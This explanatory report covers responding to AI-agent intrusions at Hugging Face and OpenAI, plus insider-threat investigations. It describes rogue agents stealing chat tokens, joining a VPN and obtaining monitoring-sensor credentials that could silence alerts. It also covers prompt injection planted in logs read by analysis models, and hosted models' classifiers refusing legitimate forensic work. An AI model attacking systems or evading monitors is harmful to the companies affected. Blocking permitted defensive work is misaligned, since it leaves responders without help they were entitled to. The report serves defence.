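The two companies also disagreed about what Cathedral had done. Anthropic accused it of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its activity inside the systems, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. The dispute mattered for restoring the services because, if the only known intruder's account may be incomplete, the team has to check or replace every credential and setting the intruder could have reached, including those it says it never touched.

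## Responding when tools and channels may be compromised

Replacing every credential an intruder could have reached is harder if the intruder can read the messages the team uses to plan the work. Responders normally coordinate in the company's chat, log in through its identity system and follow events through its monitoring tools. An intruder who controls any of these may be able to watch the response, obstruct it or collect the new credentials.

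### Intruders inside the response

Scattered Spider is a criminal group that steals large companies' data and extorts them. Its members frequently join victims' incident calls, according to CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory written with the FBI and Canadian, Australian and British agencies and updated in July 2025. They also search victims' Slack, Teams and email for signs that anyone has noticed them. The agencies think the group does this to learn how defenders are hunting it and to prepare new ways in. Its members sometimes create an account for an invented employee and support it with fake social media profiles.

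The agents that broke into Hugging Face had the means to do something similar. OpenAI says that by 12 July they held every type of token for the company's messaging platform. It describes them checking that the tokens worked and does not describe them reading the responders' conversations, but Hugging Face could not have assumed that its chat was private. The agents also used a stolen key to enrol an outside machine in the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect remotely. noze reports that they could reach 181 enrolled devices from there, and they downloaded source code available only from inside the network.

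At OpenAI, agents had read credentials for a monitoring tool's sensors less than three hours after that tool raised the alert of 19 July. Such credentials might let an intruder switch off a sensor or send it false readings, depending on their permissions. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did either, but from then on, the absence of alerts was weaker evidence that they had stopped.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the people and tools that oversee an AI system as targets of attack. Overseers need to know what the system is doing and be able to intervene. A team can lose one ability and keep the other, for example if it no longer trusts its monitoring of an agent but can still cut the agent's connection.

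### Building outwards from a trusted core

Responders can't check everything at once. They can start with a few things that don't depend on the suspect systems and use those to check the rest.

The response depends on a small group of people with clean devices. These are new machines, or machines rebuilt from a known-good image, that have never joined the company's network or signed in to a company account. Copying saved passwords onto them would undo the separation. Members of the group should verify one another's identities in person if possible. A call from a familiar number is weaker proof, because Scattered Spider has persuaded mobile carriers to transfer victims' numbers to phones it controls. Outside specialists can bring their own equipment and have less reason to defend earlier decisions. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and others to validate its key findings.

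The group then needs an out-of-band channel, one that doesn't depend on the systems under suspicion. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint guidance from five countries published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, lists discussing an incident over the affected network as a common mistake. A separate messaging app doesn't solve the problem if staff log in with company accounts or receive the invitation by company email. The channel should stay private even if an intruder controls the company's email, chat, VPN and login system. One person should admit each participant by name, after confirming their identity by another route.

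This slows the response, and colleagues outside the group may duplicate work or undo it by accident. Keeping some routine conversation going in the ordinary chat may also help, since a security team that suddenly goes silent could alert an intruder.

Next, the team copies the logs to storage that the company's usual administrators can't alter, because an intruder may be using an administrator's account. The team still has to compare the copies with records held elsewhere, since an intruder may already have altered the originals. The five-nation guidance recommends collecting evidence before making any repairs and keeping logs for at least a year.

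With these in place, the team can turn to the identity systems, which decide who may log in and what they may do, and then to everything that relies on them. Emergency containment shouldn't wait for this, because unplugging a machine doesn't require a trustworthy login.

### Why the order of replacing credentials matters

Suppose the company with the file-sending agent replaces the agent's key and stores the new one in its password vault. An intruder who still has administrator access to the vault reads the new key a minute later. The company is now worse off in one respect, because it wrongly believes it has shut the intruder out.

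Stolen signing keys are a less obvious problem. In many networks, a user proves their identity once and receives a signed ticket or token, which other systems accept because the signature is valid. Anyone who holds the signing key can produce a ticket for any user without knowing a password. If the company changes 5,000 passwords but keeps the same signing key, the intruder can still forge tickets.

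In the July incidents, agents at Hugging Face recovered a signing key and made their own short-lived tokens, so they no longer had to steal any. At OpenAI, agents found leftover key material on 19 July that let them create new administrator credentials at will, so they didn't need to maintain a foothold. Deleting the accounts they had made would not have kept out an agent with a working key.

*Step By Step Through Enterprise Password Resets*, a 2022 guide from the incident response company Mandiant, begins with the account that signs login tickets in Active Directory, Microsoft's identity system. It recommends resetting that account's password twice, ten hours apart. Active Directory stores the last two passwords, so a single reset leaves the old one in its history. The first change has to reach every server before the second is made, or legitimate logins may fail. Accounts the investigation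 has found to be compromised are reset next, followed by other privileged accounts and then the rest.

Resetting only the accounts known to be compromised would leave the intruder with access to any that the investigation missed. The five-nation guidance also warns against premature resets, because the intruder may respond by creating a new credential or forging an authentication ticket. According to Mandiant, a full reset is often the most complex part of a recovery. Accounts that programs use to log in to other programs cause the most trouble, because changing a password in one place can break a service that nobody remembered was using it. Preparing a list of these accounts in advance can save days.

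Before the reset, the team also has to check which outside systems the company trusts to confirm identities. Scattered Spider used to add its own identity provider to a victim's login system, which let the group keep logging in after the victim changed its passwords. CISA hasn't identified this as a current tactic, but checking for it takes much less time than a reset.

A mass credential reset creates another opening for intruders. Hundreds of locked-out employees will call the help desk, and Scattered Spider's members pose as employees to get passwords reset. If the help desk relaxes its checks to shorten the queue, it may give a new credential directly to the intruder. Mandiant advises deciding in advance how staff will verify callers.

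### When hosted models refuse forensic work

Tools can also fail responders without tampering. Hugging Face first sent its attack data to leading commercial models over the internet. The models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, the models were Claude Opus and Fable.

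These refusals fit a policy Anthropic had described two weeks earlier. The Stack quotes the company as saying on 30 June that it deliberately set its safety classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. A wrongly blocked request delays the customer, and that delay can be much more harmful during an intrusion than in everyday use.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one with downloadable weights) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. They ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines to help undo the agents' encryption, decode their commands and build an interface for following their actions. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

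Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. If it had used a hosted OpenAI model that agreed to help, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it, which it could not have known at the time.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should choose and test a local model before an incident. Lee, writing for SANS, argues that a procedure for requesting exceptions from the provider of a hosted model is no substitute for one. The intrusion began on a Saturday, when such a request might have gone unanswered for days. A local model also keeps working if the team has to disconnect the company from the internet.

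### Whether the local model deserves trust

A local model could also be compromised. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia, whose company Tumeryk promotes trust scores for AI models, says organisations should test open models for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in code. The concern is reasonable despite Valia's commercial interest, because a model with a backdoor might overlook a particular attacker's activity. The checks that could reveal this are slow and incomplete. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that GLM-5.2 overlooked activity in this way.

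Hosted models have the same problem, since customers can't inspect their weights. A team using a local model can at least limit the damage by running it without an internet connection, giving it copies of the logs but no working credentials, and letting it propose actions but not carry them out. The model then can't leak evidence, although its findings can still mislead the people who read them.

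A team that downloads a model during an incident may do so over a compromised network. Storing a copy offline beforehand and recording its hash avoids this risk. The team can also test that copy on an old incident that people have already reconstructed, to find out how many known events it misses and how many false ones it adds.

### The argument over safeguards

Critics say the refusals burden defenders rather than attackers. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA, in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers have capable models. The chip company Nvidia made a similar case when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance that month to promote open tools for defenders.

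Supporters of safeguards point out that attackers have tricked models by claiming to do defensive work, so an exception for anyone who claims to be a responder would be easy to abuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he rejects the claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, as Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in some cases, and wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

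Refusals by hosted models mainly slow down defenders if attackers can get nearly the same help from a free model, but they deny attackers something valuable if hosted models are much more capable. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that refusals can harm a legitimate investigation, but not of how many attacks they prevent. The attacking models in that case came from inside a laboratory that had deliberately reduced their safeguards, so stricter rules for customers would not have stopped the attack.

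Under trusted access, AI providers relax restrictions for organisations they have vetted. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic limits its most capable hacking models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its programme by 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. This access could help improve defences but came too late for the first analysis.

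Organisations that join before an incident avoid that delay. They still have to send evidence to the provider, which requires a working connection and an uncompromised account. An intruder who stole a responder's login might gain access to the less restricted model. Trusted access therefore works better alongside a tested local model than in place of one.

### Text in logs that manipulates the model reading it

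An attacker can influence what a log records, for example by choosing the name under which a program identifies itself. If a security team gives the log to a language model, the attacker's text becomes part of the model's prompt, and the model may follow instructions hidden in it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) treats this as a distinct kind of indirect prompt injection, because the malicious text is in the evidence the model has to examine.

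The study covers three jobs that security teams give to models: classifying events, summarising them and recommending a response. The researchers compared an undefended model with three defences, using 200 logs for each condition. One defence separated instructions from evidence more clearly in the prompt, another cleaned the log's fields, and the third restricted the form of the model's answer. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models.

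The harm a manipulated model can cause depends on its task. A manipulated classification could hide one event, while a manipulated recommendation could lead staff to disable a working defence. Restricting the model to the answers "harmless" and "suspicious" prevents the bad recommendation, but the model could still misclassify an event.

Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, for instance by checking that every record given to the model appears in its output. People can also review a sample of the records the model dismissed. Suppose the model called 10,000 records harmless, and a reviewer checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. Up to about 1% of the 10,000, or 100 records, could still be wrong, and these might include the attacker's most important actions. It therefore makes sense to review every dismissed record that involves an administrator account or contains text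 resembling an instruction, and to sample only the rest.

The same hazard applies when a company uses models to sort its alerts, as Hugging Face did. Successful manipulation at that stage could delay the response.

### Records full of an agent's false statements

An attacking agent can also mislead investigators unintentionally. Language models sometimes make false statements, so an agent's notes may describe access it never gained. At Hugging Face, responders had to separate the agents' real actions from their monologues.

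The line "customer database copied" in an agent's log shows only that the agent wrote it. The database's own records might confirm the copy, and network records might show whether enough data left the company to account for it.

When no other record exists, the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent claims to have stolen a password, the company should usually replace the password, because doing so does little harm even if the claim is false. If the company tells customers that someone has stolen their data, it should have better evidence, or at least state clearly that it is unsure.

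The model that analyses the logs can also invent events, so an investigation may contain false statements from both the attacker's AI and the defender's. Invented events are easier to catch if the model has to cite a record for every finding, because software can then check that the record exists and a person can check that it supports the finding. Hugging Face says its AI analysis separated genuine damage from decoy activity, but its disclosure doesn't include an error rate for this.

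The Cloud Security Alliance recommends using AI to filter out such invented evidence before it reaches an analyst. This saves time, but a filter can also discard real evidence that looks absurd. The Hugging Face agents, for example, took many actions that no competent human would take. The team should keep the original records and be able to see what the filter removed.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's recommendations

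The Alliance released its post-mortem on 27 July, four days after holding a meeting with nearly 700 security chiefs. According to the announcement by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the editors were Gadi Evron, chief executive of the security company Knostic, and David Cross, security chief at the software company Atlassian. The ten authors included Lee and Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA who now runs the security conference company RSAC, as well as the Alliance's chief executive and chief analyst, Knostic's technology chief, and the security chief of the car maker Rivian.

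The document draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders, which gives it more weight than outside commentary. Some of the people who wrote it work for organisations that stand to gain from greater spending on security, and the Alliance advertises a related training course beside the download. The recommendations rest largely on one incident and on expert judgement, and nobody has yet compared companies that follow them with companies that don't.

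The announcement lists actions without prices, so the costs below are inferences from what each action involves.

| When | Action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| This week | Form a response team for AI agents under a named executive | Senior staff's time |
| This week | List high-risk agents, such as those with credentials or internet access | Days of searching, since some teams may have set up agents informally |
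| This week | Block the riskiest agents' outbound connections by default and add an independent emergency shutdown | Tasks fail until someone approves the connections they need; a mistaken shutdown interrupts service |
| This week | Reduce the number of permanently valid credentials | Staff and agents have to wait for temporary access |
| This week | Confirm that logs capture agents' activity in full | Storage, and a large store of sensitive data to protect |
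| This month | Detect patterns across agents, identities and systems | Engineering work and new false alarms |
| This month | Test whether a model, including an open-weight fallback, can analyse malicious code | Suitable hardware, and regular retesting |
| This month | Practise rapid recovery from known-good images | Spare machines, staff time and perhaps an interruption |
| This quarter | Run a table-top exercise | A day or so for several senior people |
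| This quarter | Set interim rules for agents' identities, spending and evidence | Slower deployment; a spending limit could stop useful work midway |
| This quarter | Include agents in identity, access and change management | Continuing administrative work |

Some of these measures can undermine one another. Full logs help investigators, but they may contain credentials that an intruder could use. A spending limit that stops a runaway agent could also stop the model that investigators are using to analyse the attack, so the investigation needs a separate budget. An emergency shutdown is independent only if it works without the company's ordinary login system.

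Lee also highlights the post-mortem's recommendation to plant fake credentials and systems as traps. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so an alert from one is strong evidence of an intruder or a misbehaving agent. The main drawbacks are upkeep and occasional accidental triggers by employees. The traps lose their value if the team discusses them in a chat that the intruder can read.

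A small company may be unable to afford hardware for a large model that it hopes never to need. The Alliance compares the reserve model to an incident-response retainer, an agreement that secures specialists' help in advance. A small company could ask its specialists to bring a tested model. An out-of-band channel and protected copies of the logs cost far less, and any company can set them up beforehand.

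The Alliance's suggested exercises include a model that refuses forensic work, an agent that attacks another company, and several serious breaches at once. The scenarios in the announcement don't include losing the team's own chat, VPN and login system. Adding that loss to an exercise would take very little work and would quickly show whether the emergency contact list is stored somewhere the team could no longer access.

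## Handling suspicion of insiders

A private channel keeps outsiders out of the response, but it doesn't help if a member of the response team caused the incident. Managers then have to investigate colleagues, usually before they know that any insider is involved. They risk alerting a guilty employee, who may then destroy evidence, or ruining an innocent employee's career while the culprit keeps working.

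### What AI companies could establish

In the summer of 2024, training runs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, kept failing, and its engineers couldn't find out why. On 30 July a team member noticed by chance that code on one machine had been altered. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and an intern, Tian Keyu, had used it. The team's leader asked Tian why he had used it and opened an investigation, and the next day colleagues found what looked like sabotage code in Tian's personal directory. This account comes from a document that three named former colleagues vouch for. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 described the document in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

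ByteDance ended the internship and at first left further discipline to Tian's university. It later sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. A company insider told 凤凰网科技 that ByteDance sued because Tian kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern (*被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, 2026). The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the rest. ByteDance has appealed.

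Tian now admits to interfering with a fellow intern's programs, but only about five times in ten days, and says the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs. According to ByteDance's internal notice, the interference took place in June and July and stemmed from a grievance over resources. The former colleagues describe four months of disruption to two projects, including a strategically important video model, but ByteDance maintained in its lawsuit that no official projects had suffered (TechNode, 2024). The accounts now agree that Tian interfered, but differ on the length, scale and motive. The colleagues also say that Tian sat in on the meetings where they tried to find the fault. If so, Tian could follow the investigation and influence where they looked.

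xAI has disclosed much less about who changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Early on 14 May 2025, an "unauthorized modification" directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement that VentureBeat reproduces. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got round xAI's review process. The company published Grok's standing instructions, promised new checks on employees' edits, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Neowin notes that it did not disclose who was responsible.

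Outsiders cannot tell whether an employee made the change or an intruder used an employee's account. xAI's measures made sense either way. But xAI had also blamed an employee for an unapproved change in February, so staff could still bypass the review three months after a clear warning.

In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted hacking-capable model, through a contractor's permissions. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had detected nothing beyond that environment. The contractor might have lent someone a login, which would make them an insider, or had it stolen, but Anthropic's statement doesn't establish that either happened. Suspending the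 permissions would have been the right first step in both cases.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer with no authority to use the room, near it about six times. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television. The earlier footage was weak evidence because plenty of people walk past a conference room, but very few would have an innocent reason to look behind that television.

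OpenAI contacted the FBI and fired Alfozan, whom agents arrested on 9 October. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. It based this on a search of about two weeks, so later findings were still possible.

Officials spoke of foreign threats from the start, although the complaint alleged no spying. In October, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. By late November they had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of meetings at OpenAI, and what they called trade-secret material on his computer, but they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or trade-secret theft. The judge released Alfozan on a $1 million bond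 and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting conversations, and his trial is due to begin in January.

Intent is often harder to establish than the act. In a Beijing case from 2024, an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to an old server and deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data and models. Wang said he thought the data was no longer needed. The logs could show what he had deleted but not why. Prosecutors used his messages to an acquaintance to argue that he wanted space to run the acquaintance's model on company hardware. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months, and his appeal failed, according to 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). A month before the deletion, the company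 had told staff that they would lose access to the server, but Wang's old password still worked. Cancelling the password would have prevented the loss without anyone having to suspect him.

### Why screening mostly accuses the innocent

An organisation that fears an insider may want to test everyone, for example with software that scores employees' behaviour. Suppose two of its 5,000 staff are guilty, and the test flags 90% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. On average it flags 1.8 guilty people and 50 innocent ones. Only 3.5% of the roughly 52 people flagged are guilty, which again follows from Bayes' rule when the base rate is very low.

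If clearing each person took 40 hours of work, the 52 inquiries would occupy one investigator for a year. The test would also have a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two insiders. A flagged employee would be as likely to be guilty as innocent only if the test flagged about one in 2,800 innocent people.

In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council calculated that in a workforce of 10,000 with ten spies, a polygraph test set to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent employees.

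The same test is much more useful once specific evidence has narrowed the field.

| People tested | Insiders among them | Average number flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff | 2 | 52 | 3.5% |
| 200 people with access to the training system | 1 | 2.9 | 31% |
| 10 people who could have changed the file | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| 10 people, none of them responsible | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

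At ByteDance, the login record narrowed the possible accounts to two before anyone searched a directory. It makes sense to work in that order, starting with the altered file and finding out who could have altered it. The main danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that the group under investigation doesn't include the culprit. Everyone the investigators flag is then innocent, and a more accurate test doesn't help.

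### Mole hunts

The CIA once investigated its own officers on weak evidence. James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the agency from 1954 to 1974, came to believe Anatoliy Golitsyn, a Soviet defector, in the early 1960s. Golitsyn said that the KGB had a mole, or hidden spy, inside the CIA, but he could offer only fragments of information, such as that the mole's surname began with K. David Wise's *Molehunt* (1992) describes how the search spread to dozens of officers, stalled careers and disrupted the agency's work against the Soviet Union.

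The hunt never found a mole. Peter Karlow, whose surname fitted the clue, had to leave the CIA in 1963 and was compensated only decades later, after Congress passed a law allowing it. The CIA also confined another defector, Yuri Nosenko, for about three years because it suspected that the KGB had sent him to mislead the agency.

An organisation that has wrongly suspected its staff can later trust them too much. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, while living well beyond his salary. Some historians think the agency was slow to suspect him partly because its officers remembered Angleton's hunt for moles. That is hard to prove, and Ames also passed two lie-detector tests during those years, which gave his colleagues a more immediate reason to trust him.

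In the late 1990s, the FBI was looking for a spy who had done serious damage. It suspected an innocent man, the CIA counterintelligence officer Brian Kelley, and missed the real spy. Agents searched Kelley's home and found a map of a park marked with times, which they took for a plan of secret drop sites but which was a record of his jogging. They sent a man to his door posing as a Russian contact, and Kelley reported the visit. The CIA suspended him in 1999, and agents questioned his relatives.

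The spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. In late 2000, the bureau bought a KGB file that included a recording of the spy's voice. Its agents expected to hear Kelley but recognised Hanssen, and they arrested him in February 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2003 that the FBI had been far too slow to consider its own employees. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had raised concerns about him in 1990, and nobody had followed them up. The bureau never gave Hanssen a lie-detector test in his 25 years there, and in the late 1980s it assigned him to study reports of spies within the FBI.

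Kelley's pursuers also made the mistake of treating clean searches and a passed lie-detector test as signs of an exceptionally skilled spy. A test is pointless if either result would count against the suspect. Suppose an innocent officer would report a stranger's approach 90% of the time and a spy 30% of the time. Kelley did report one, which should have lowered a 50% suspicion to 25%. That might not have cleared him, but some of the investigators should then have looked elsewhere.

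Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and other high-security organisations. The first is not to assume that serious insider problems are "not in my organization", an assumption that describes the FBI's error well. Others are not to rely on background checks and not to assume that people will read warning signs correctly. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, his views had alarmed some of his colleagues, but his written evaluations were favourable. Investigators who looked into his emails to an extremist preacher relied on those evaluations and dropped the matter.

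Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose disasters, so their cases can't show how many organisations ignored similar signs without harm. Plenty of harmless people make odd remarks, though after an attack such a remark looks like an obvious warning. Their advice is therefore more useful for designing several independent protections than for picking out a suspect, and they similarly warn against trusting any single measure.

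### Running an inquiry

Suppose the company whose agent sends files to an unknown address finds a new line in the agent's instructions that six engineers could have added. The company first needs a small investigating group of people who could not have made the change. Seniority is a poor criterion for choosing them, because senior engineers often have the widest access. If everyone with the necessary technical knowledge could have made the change, an outside specialist can do the analysis and report to a lawyer or a board member. The group needs a communication channel separate from the company's usual systems, and the suspects' managers should learn only what they need to know.

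Before any interview, the group should copy logs, version histories and door records to protected storage and note who handled each copy. ByteDance's team leader apparently questioned Tian before colleagues searched the directory, which could have given Tian time to empty it. Similarly, Google engineer Linwei Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing less than a week after the company asked him about a file transfer, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of stealing AI secrets.

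The company can protect the agent at the same time by limiting access for everyone. It might announce that nobody may edit any agent's instructions alone. This stops a guilty engineer as effectively as suspension would, without accusing anyone. It also protects against an intruder who has stolen an engineer's login. The rule slows down all six engineers, so it needs an end date. If evidence later points strongly to one person, the company can suspend that person's access, preferably while keeping them on full pay.

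Two-person approval requires a second employee to approve a change before it takes effect. Software should enforce this, since a written rule would not have stopped whoever bypassed xAI's review. The second person also has to understand the change and feel free to refuse it. According to the indictment, Ding persuaded a colleague to scan Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. An engineer who approves a friend's edits as a similar favour provides no protection. For emergencies, the company can keep two approvers on call so that nobody has an excuse to skip approval at night.

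Employment and privacy laws, which vary by country, restrict what the group may do. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, with a narrow exception for investigating a specific loss. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights sided with a Romanian employee whose employer had read his messages without adequately warning him about the monitoring. In 2019, it accepted the secret filming of Spanish supermarket cashiers, partly because the employer had good reason to suspect theft and filmed for only ten days. A hidden camera in one room for one week is therefore easier to defend than secret monitoring of an entire staff. California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a hidden camera there should not record sound. A lawyer should approve each measure before the group uses it.

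The group also needs a way to clear people. Before it looks at an engineer's records, it should write down what result would end the inquiry into that person. For example, the group might close the file if the engineer's account was inactive when the line appeared and nobody can link the engineer to another account. One member can be assigned to argue for the person's innocence, and someone outside the group can review the case every two weeks. Once the group clears someone, the company should restore their access and tell everybody who knew of the suspicion that they were cleared. Kelley had no such route for about a year and a half, and he was cleared only after another man was arrested.

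### Secrecy against speed

Critics say secretive inquiries slow the response and discourage people from reporting problems. The first claim is sound in principle, because if only five of a company's 40 engineers know that someone has altered a file, the other 35 can't recognise related damage and may overwrite evidence. OpenAI's response in July 2026 suffered from this kind of gap, although nobody was trying to keep a secret. The people in charge didn't know about a message board that other staff had already seen.

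The recorder case is the best evidence for secrecy. If OpenAI had told all its staff about the device on 30 September, whoever planted it would probably have stayed away from the television, and the new camera would have filmed nothing useful. Ding's flight also shows how quickly a suspect can react to a question. Secrecy protects innocent people too, because it is hard to clear someone's name once it has leaked. In ByteDance's case, TechNode (2024) reported that online rumours claimed damage involving more than 8,000 chips and millions of dollars, and that the company called these claims exaggerated.

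How long secrecy is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely an insider is. Suppose that alerting a guilty employee would create a 50% chance of losing evidence worth $1 million, and that keeping the rest of the staff uninformed adds $10,000 an hour to the damage. If the probability of an insider is 4%, secrecy saves an expected $20,000, which justifies up to two hours of delay. At 60%, it saves $300,000, which justifies up to 30 hours. A team with little reason to suspect a colleague should therefore share what it knows almost immediately, but a team that finds strong evidence of an insider, such as a hidden recorder in a private room, can justify staying silent for a day or more.

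A company can also share the technical facts while keeping its suspicions secret. It could tell all 40 engineers which file changed, when, and how to check their own systems, but withhold the suspects' names and the evidence against them. This still warns a guilty engineer that somebody has noticed the change, so the company should copy the logs first, which often takes only an hour or two.

There is much less evidence that secret inquiries discourage reporting. Employees may well stay silent if they think that a report will start a secret inquiry into a friend, or that nothing will come of it. The unanswered warning about Hanssen shows that agencies can fail to act on a report, but not that secrecy discourages people from making one. No comparison of open and secret inquiries at AI companies exists. A company can reduce both worries with little effort by telling people who report a concern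 once it has looked into it, even if it can't tell them what it found.

Broad access to code helps engineers solve problems quickly, including during an incident, but it also lengthens the list of suspects after a leak and makes an unusual search harder to notice. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could once see the details of many projects unrelated to their own, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Some employees had warned for years that this was unsafe. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, and says that its main code store does not contain the model weights. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

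Need-to-know limits cause less delay if an incident leader can lift them quickly. A company could let the leader open a restricted project to a named responder for 24 hours, with a second person's approval and a full log. Responders would then get what they need within minutes, and the company would know who had seen the project.

### CERT's guidance and positive incentives

The CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied insider cases since the early 2000s. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (2022) recommends 22 practices. Many concern access, such as giving staff only the permissions their work requires, splitting sensitive tasks between people and closing accounts promptly when someone leaves. The guide also recommends a formal programme that includes human resources and legal staff, so that a company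 has a procedure before it suspects anyone.

In 2005, CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and found that a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, had preceded nearly all of them. This suggests that handling disputes well could prevent some attacks. But a recent dispute isn't good grounds for suspicion, because far more people have disputes than commit sabotage.

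CERT researchers argue in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) that employees can become resentful if a company relies only on surveillance and punishment. Positive incentives are meant to give staff reasons to act in the company's interest, by making their work engaging, strengthening their ties with colleagues and showing that the organisation supports them. In a small survey of organisations, greater perceived support was associated with fewer insider incidents. The survey can't show that support prevented incidents, since an incident may also make an organisation less supportive.

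The ByteDance case fits the theory fairly well. The company blamed Tian's anger over how it allocated resources, and Tian blamed a colleague whose behaviour team members had already reported to their manager without result. If either account is right, hearing the complaint fairly might have prevented months of failed training runs. Better treatment would probably have mattered less to Ding, who was secretly working for two other companies. Restricting access and monitoring file transfers are more promising against someone like him, and don't require a manager to guess who it will be.

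## Deciding who may act and when to tell others

Besides restricting access in advance, a company can agree on decision rights, or rules on who may order which action without asking anyone else. Officials in the European table-top exercises wanted thresholds of this kind. Without them, an engineer who notices a strange transfer at night has to find a manager and persuade them to stop a working service over what may be a false alarm.

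### Who may stop a system and who may restart it

Each decision needs a person authorised to make it, a condition that triggers it, and someone to take over if that person is unavailable. This sample is for the company whose agent sends files to an unknown address, and its times are illustrative.

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an agent's tools | Any on-call engineer, alone | An outbound transfer that nobody can explain within 15 minutes | The second on-call engineer, then software after 30 minutes |
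| Pause a model or a test | The on-call security lead or safety lead, either one alone | The model crosses a stated boundary, even if staff know which task it was doing | The incident leader |
| Isolate a system that customers rely on | The incident leader | The probability of harm passes the agreed threshold, or the harm is spreading | A deputy from another department |
| Suspend one person's access | The head of human resources, with a lawyer | Specific evidence that points to that person | An outside lawyer and a board member |
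| Notify customers and authorities | The chief lawyer | The earliest legal deadline, or a step customers could take to protect themselves | Outside counsel |
| Approve a system's return | Two people, one of whom neither runs the system nor led the response | The written conditions for return are met | A board member with a technical adviser |

Only the trigger for suspending a person depends on who or what caused the incident. One person can stop most things, but restarting them requires two people, because a needless pause of a test usually wastes a few hours, whereas a premature restart can return a compromised system to use when everyone believes it is safe. The system's business owner can advise on either decision but shouldn't have a veto.

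Successors matter because incidents often begin at night or at a weekend. If each holder answers within ten minutes 80% of the time, a power with one holder has a 20% chance of being unavailable for those ten minutes. With three holders the chance falls to 0.8%, but only if their absences are unrelated. If all three receive their alerts through the same chat system, they will all miss them when it breaks.

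The person with authority to act during an incident may also be a suspect. A simple rule is that anyone whose account, code or earlier decision is part of the inquiry automatically hands over that authority. Because the handover is routine, it doesn't accuse anyone or alert them to suspicion. The successor should not report to the person they replace. An intruder could also steal the account of whoever holds the authority and use it to order a shutdown, so staff should confirm any drastic order through an out-of-band channel.

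### OpenAI's revised response plan

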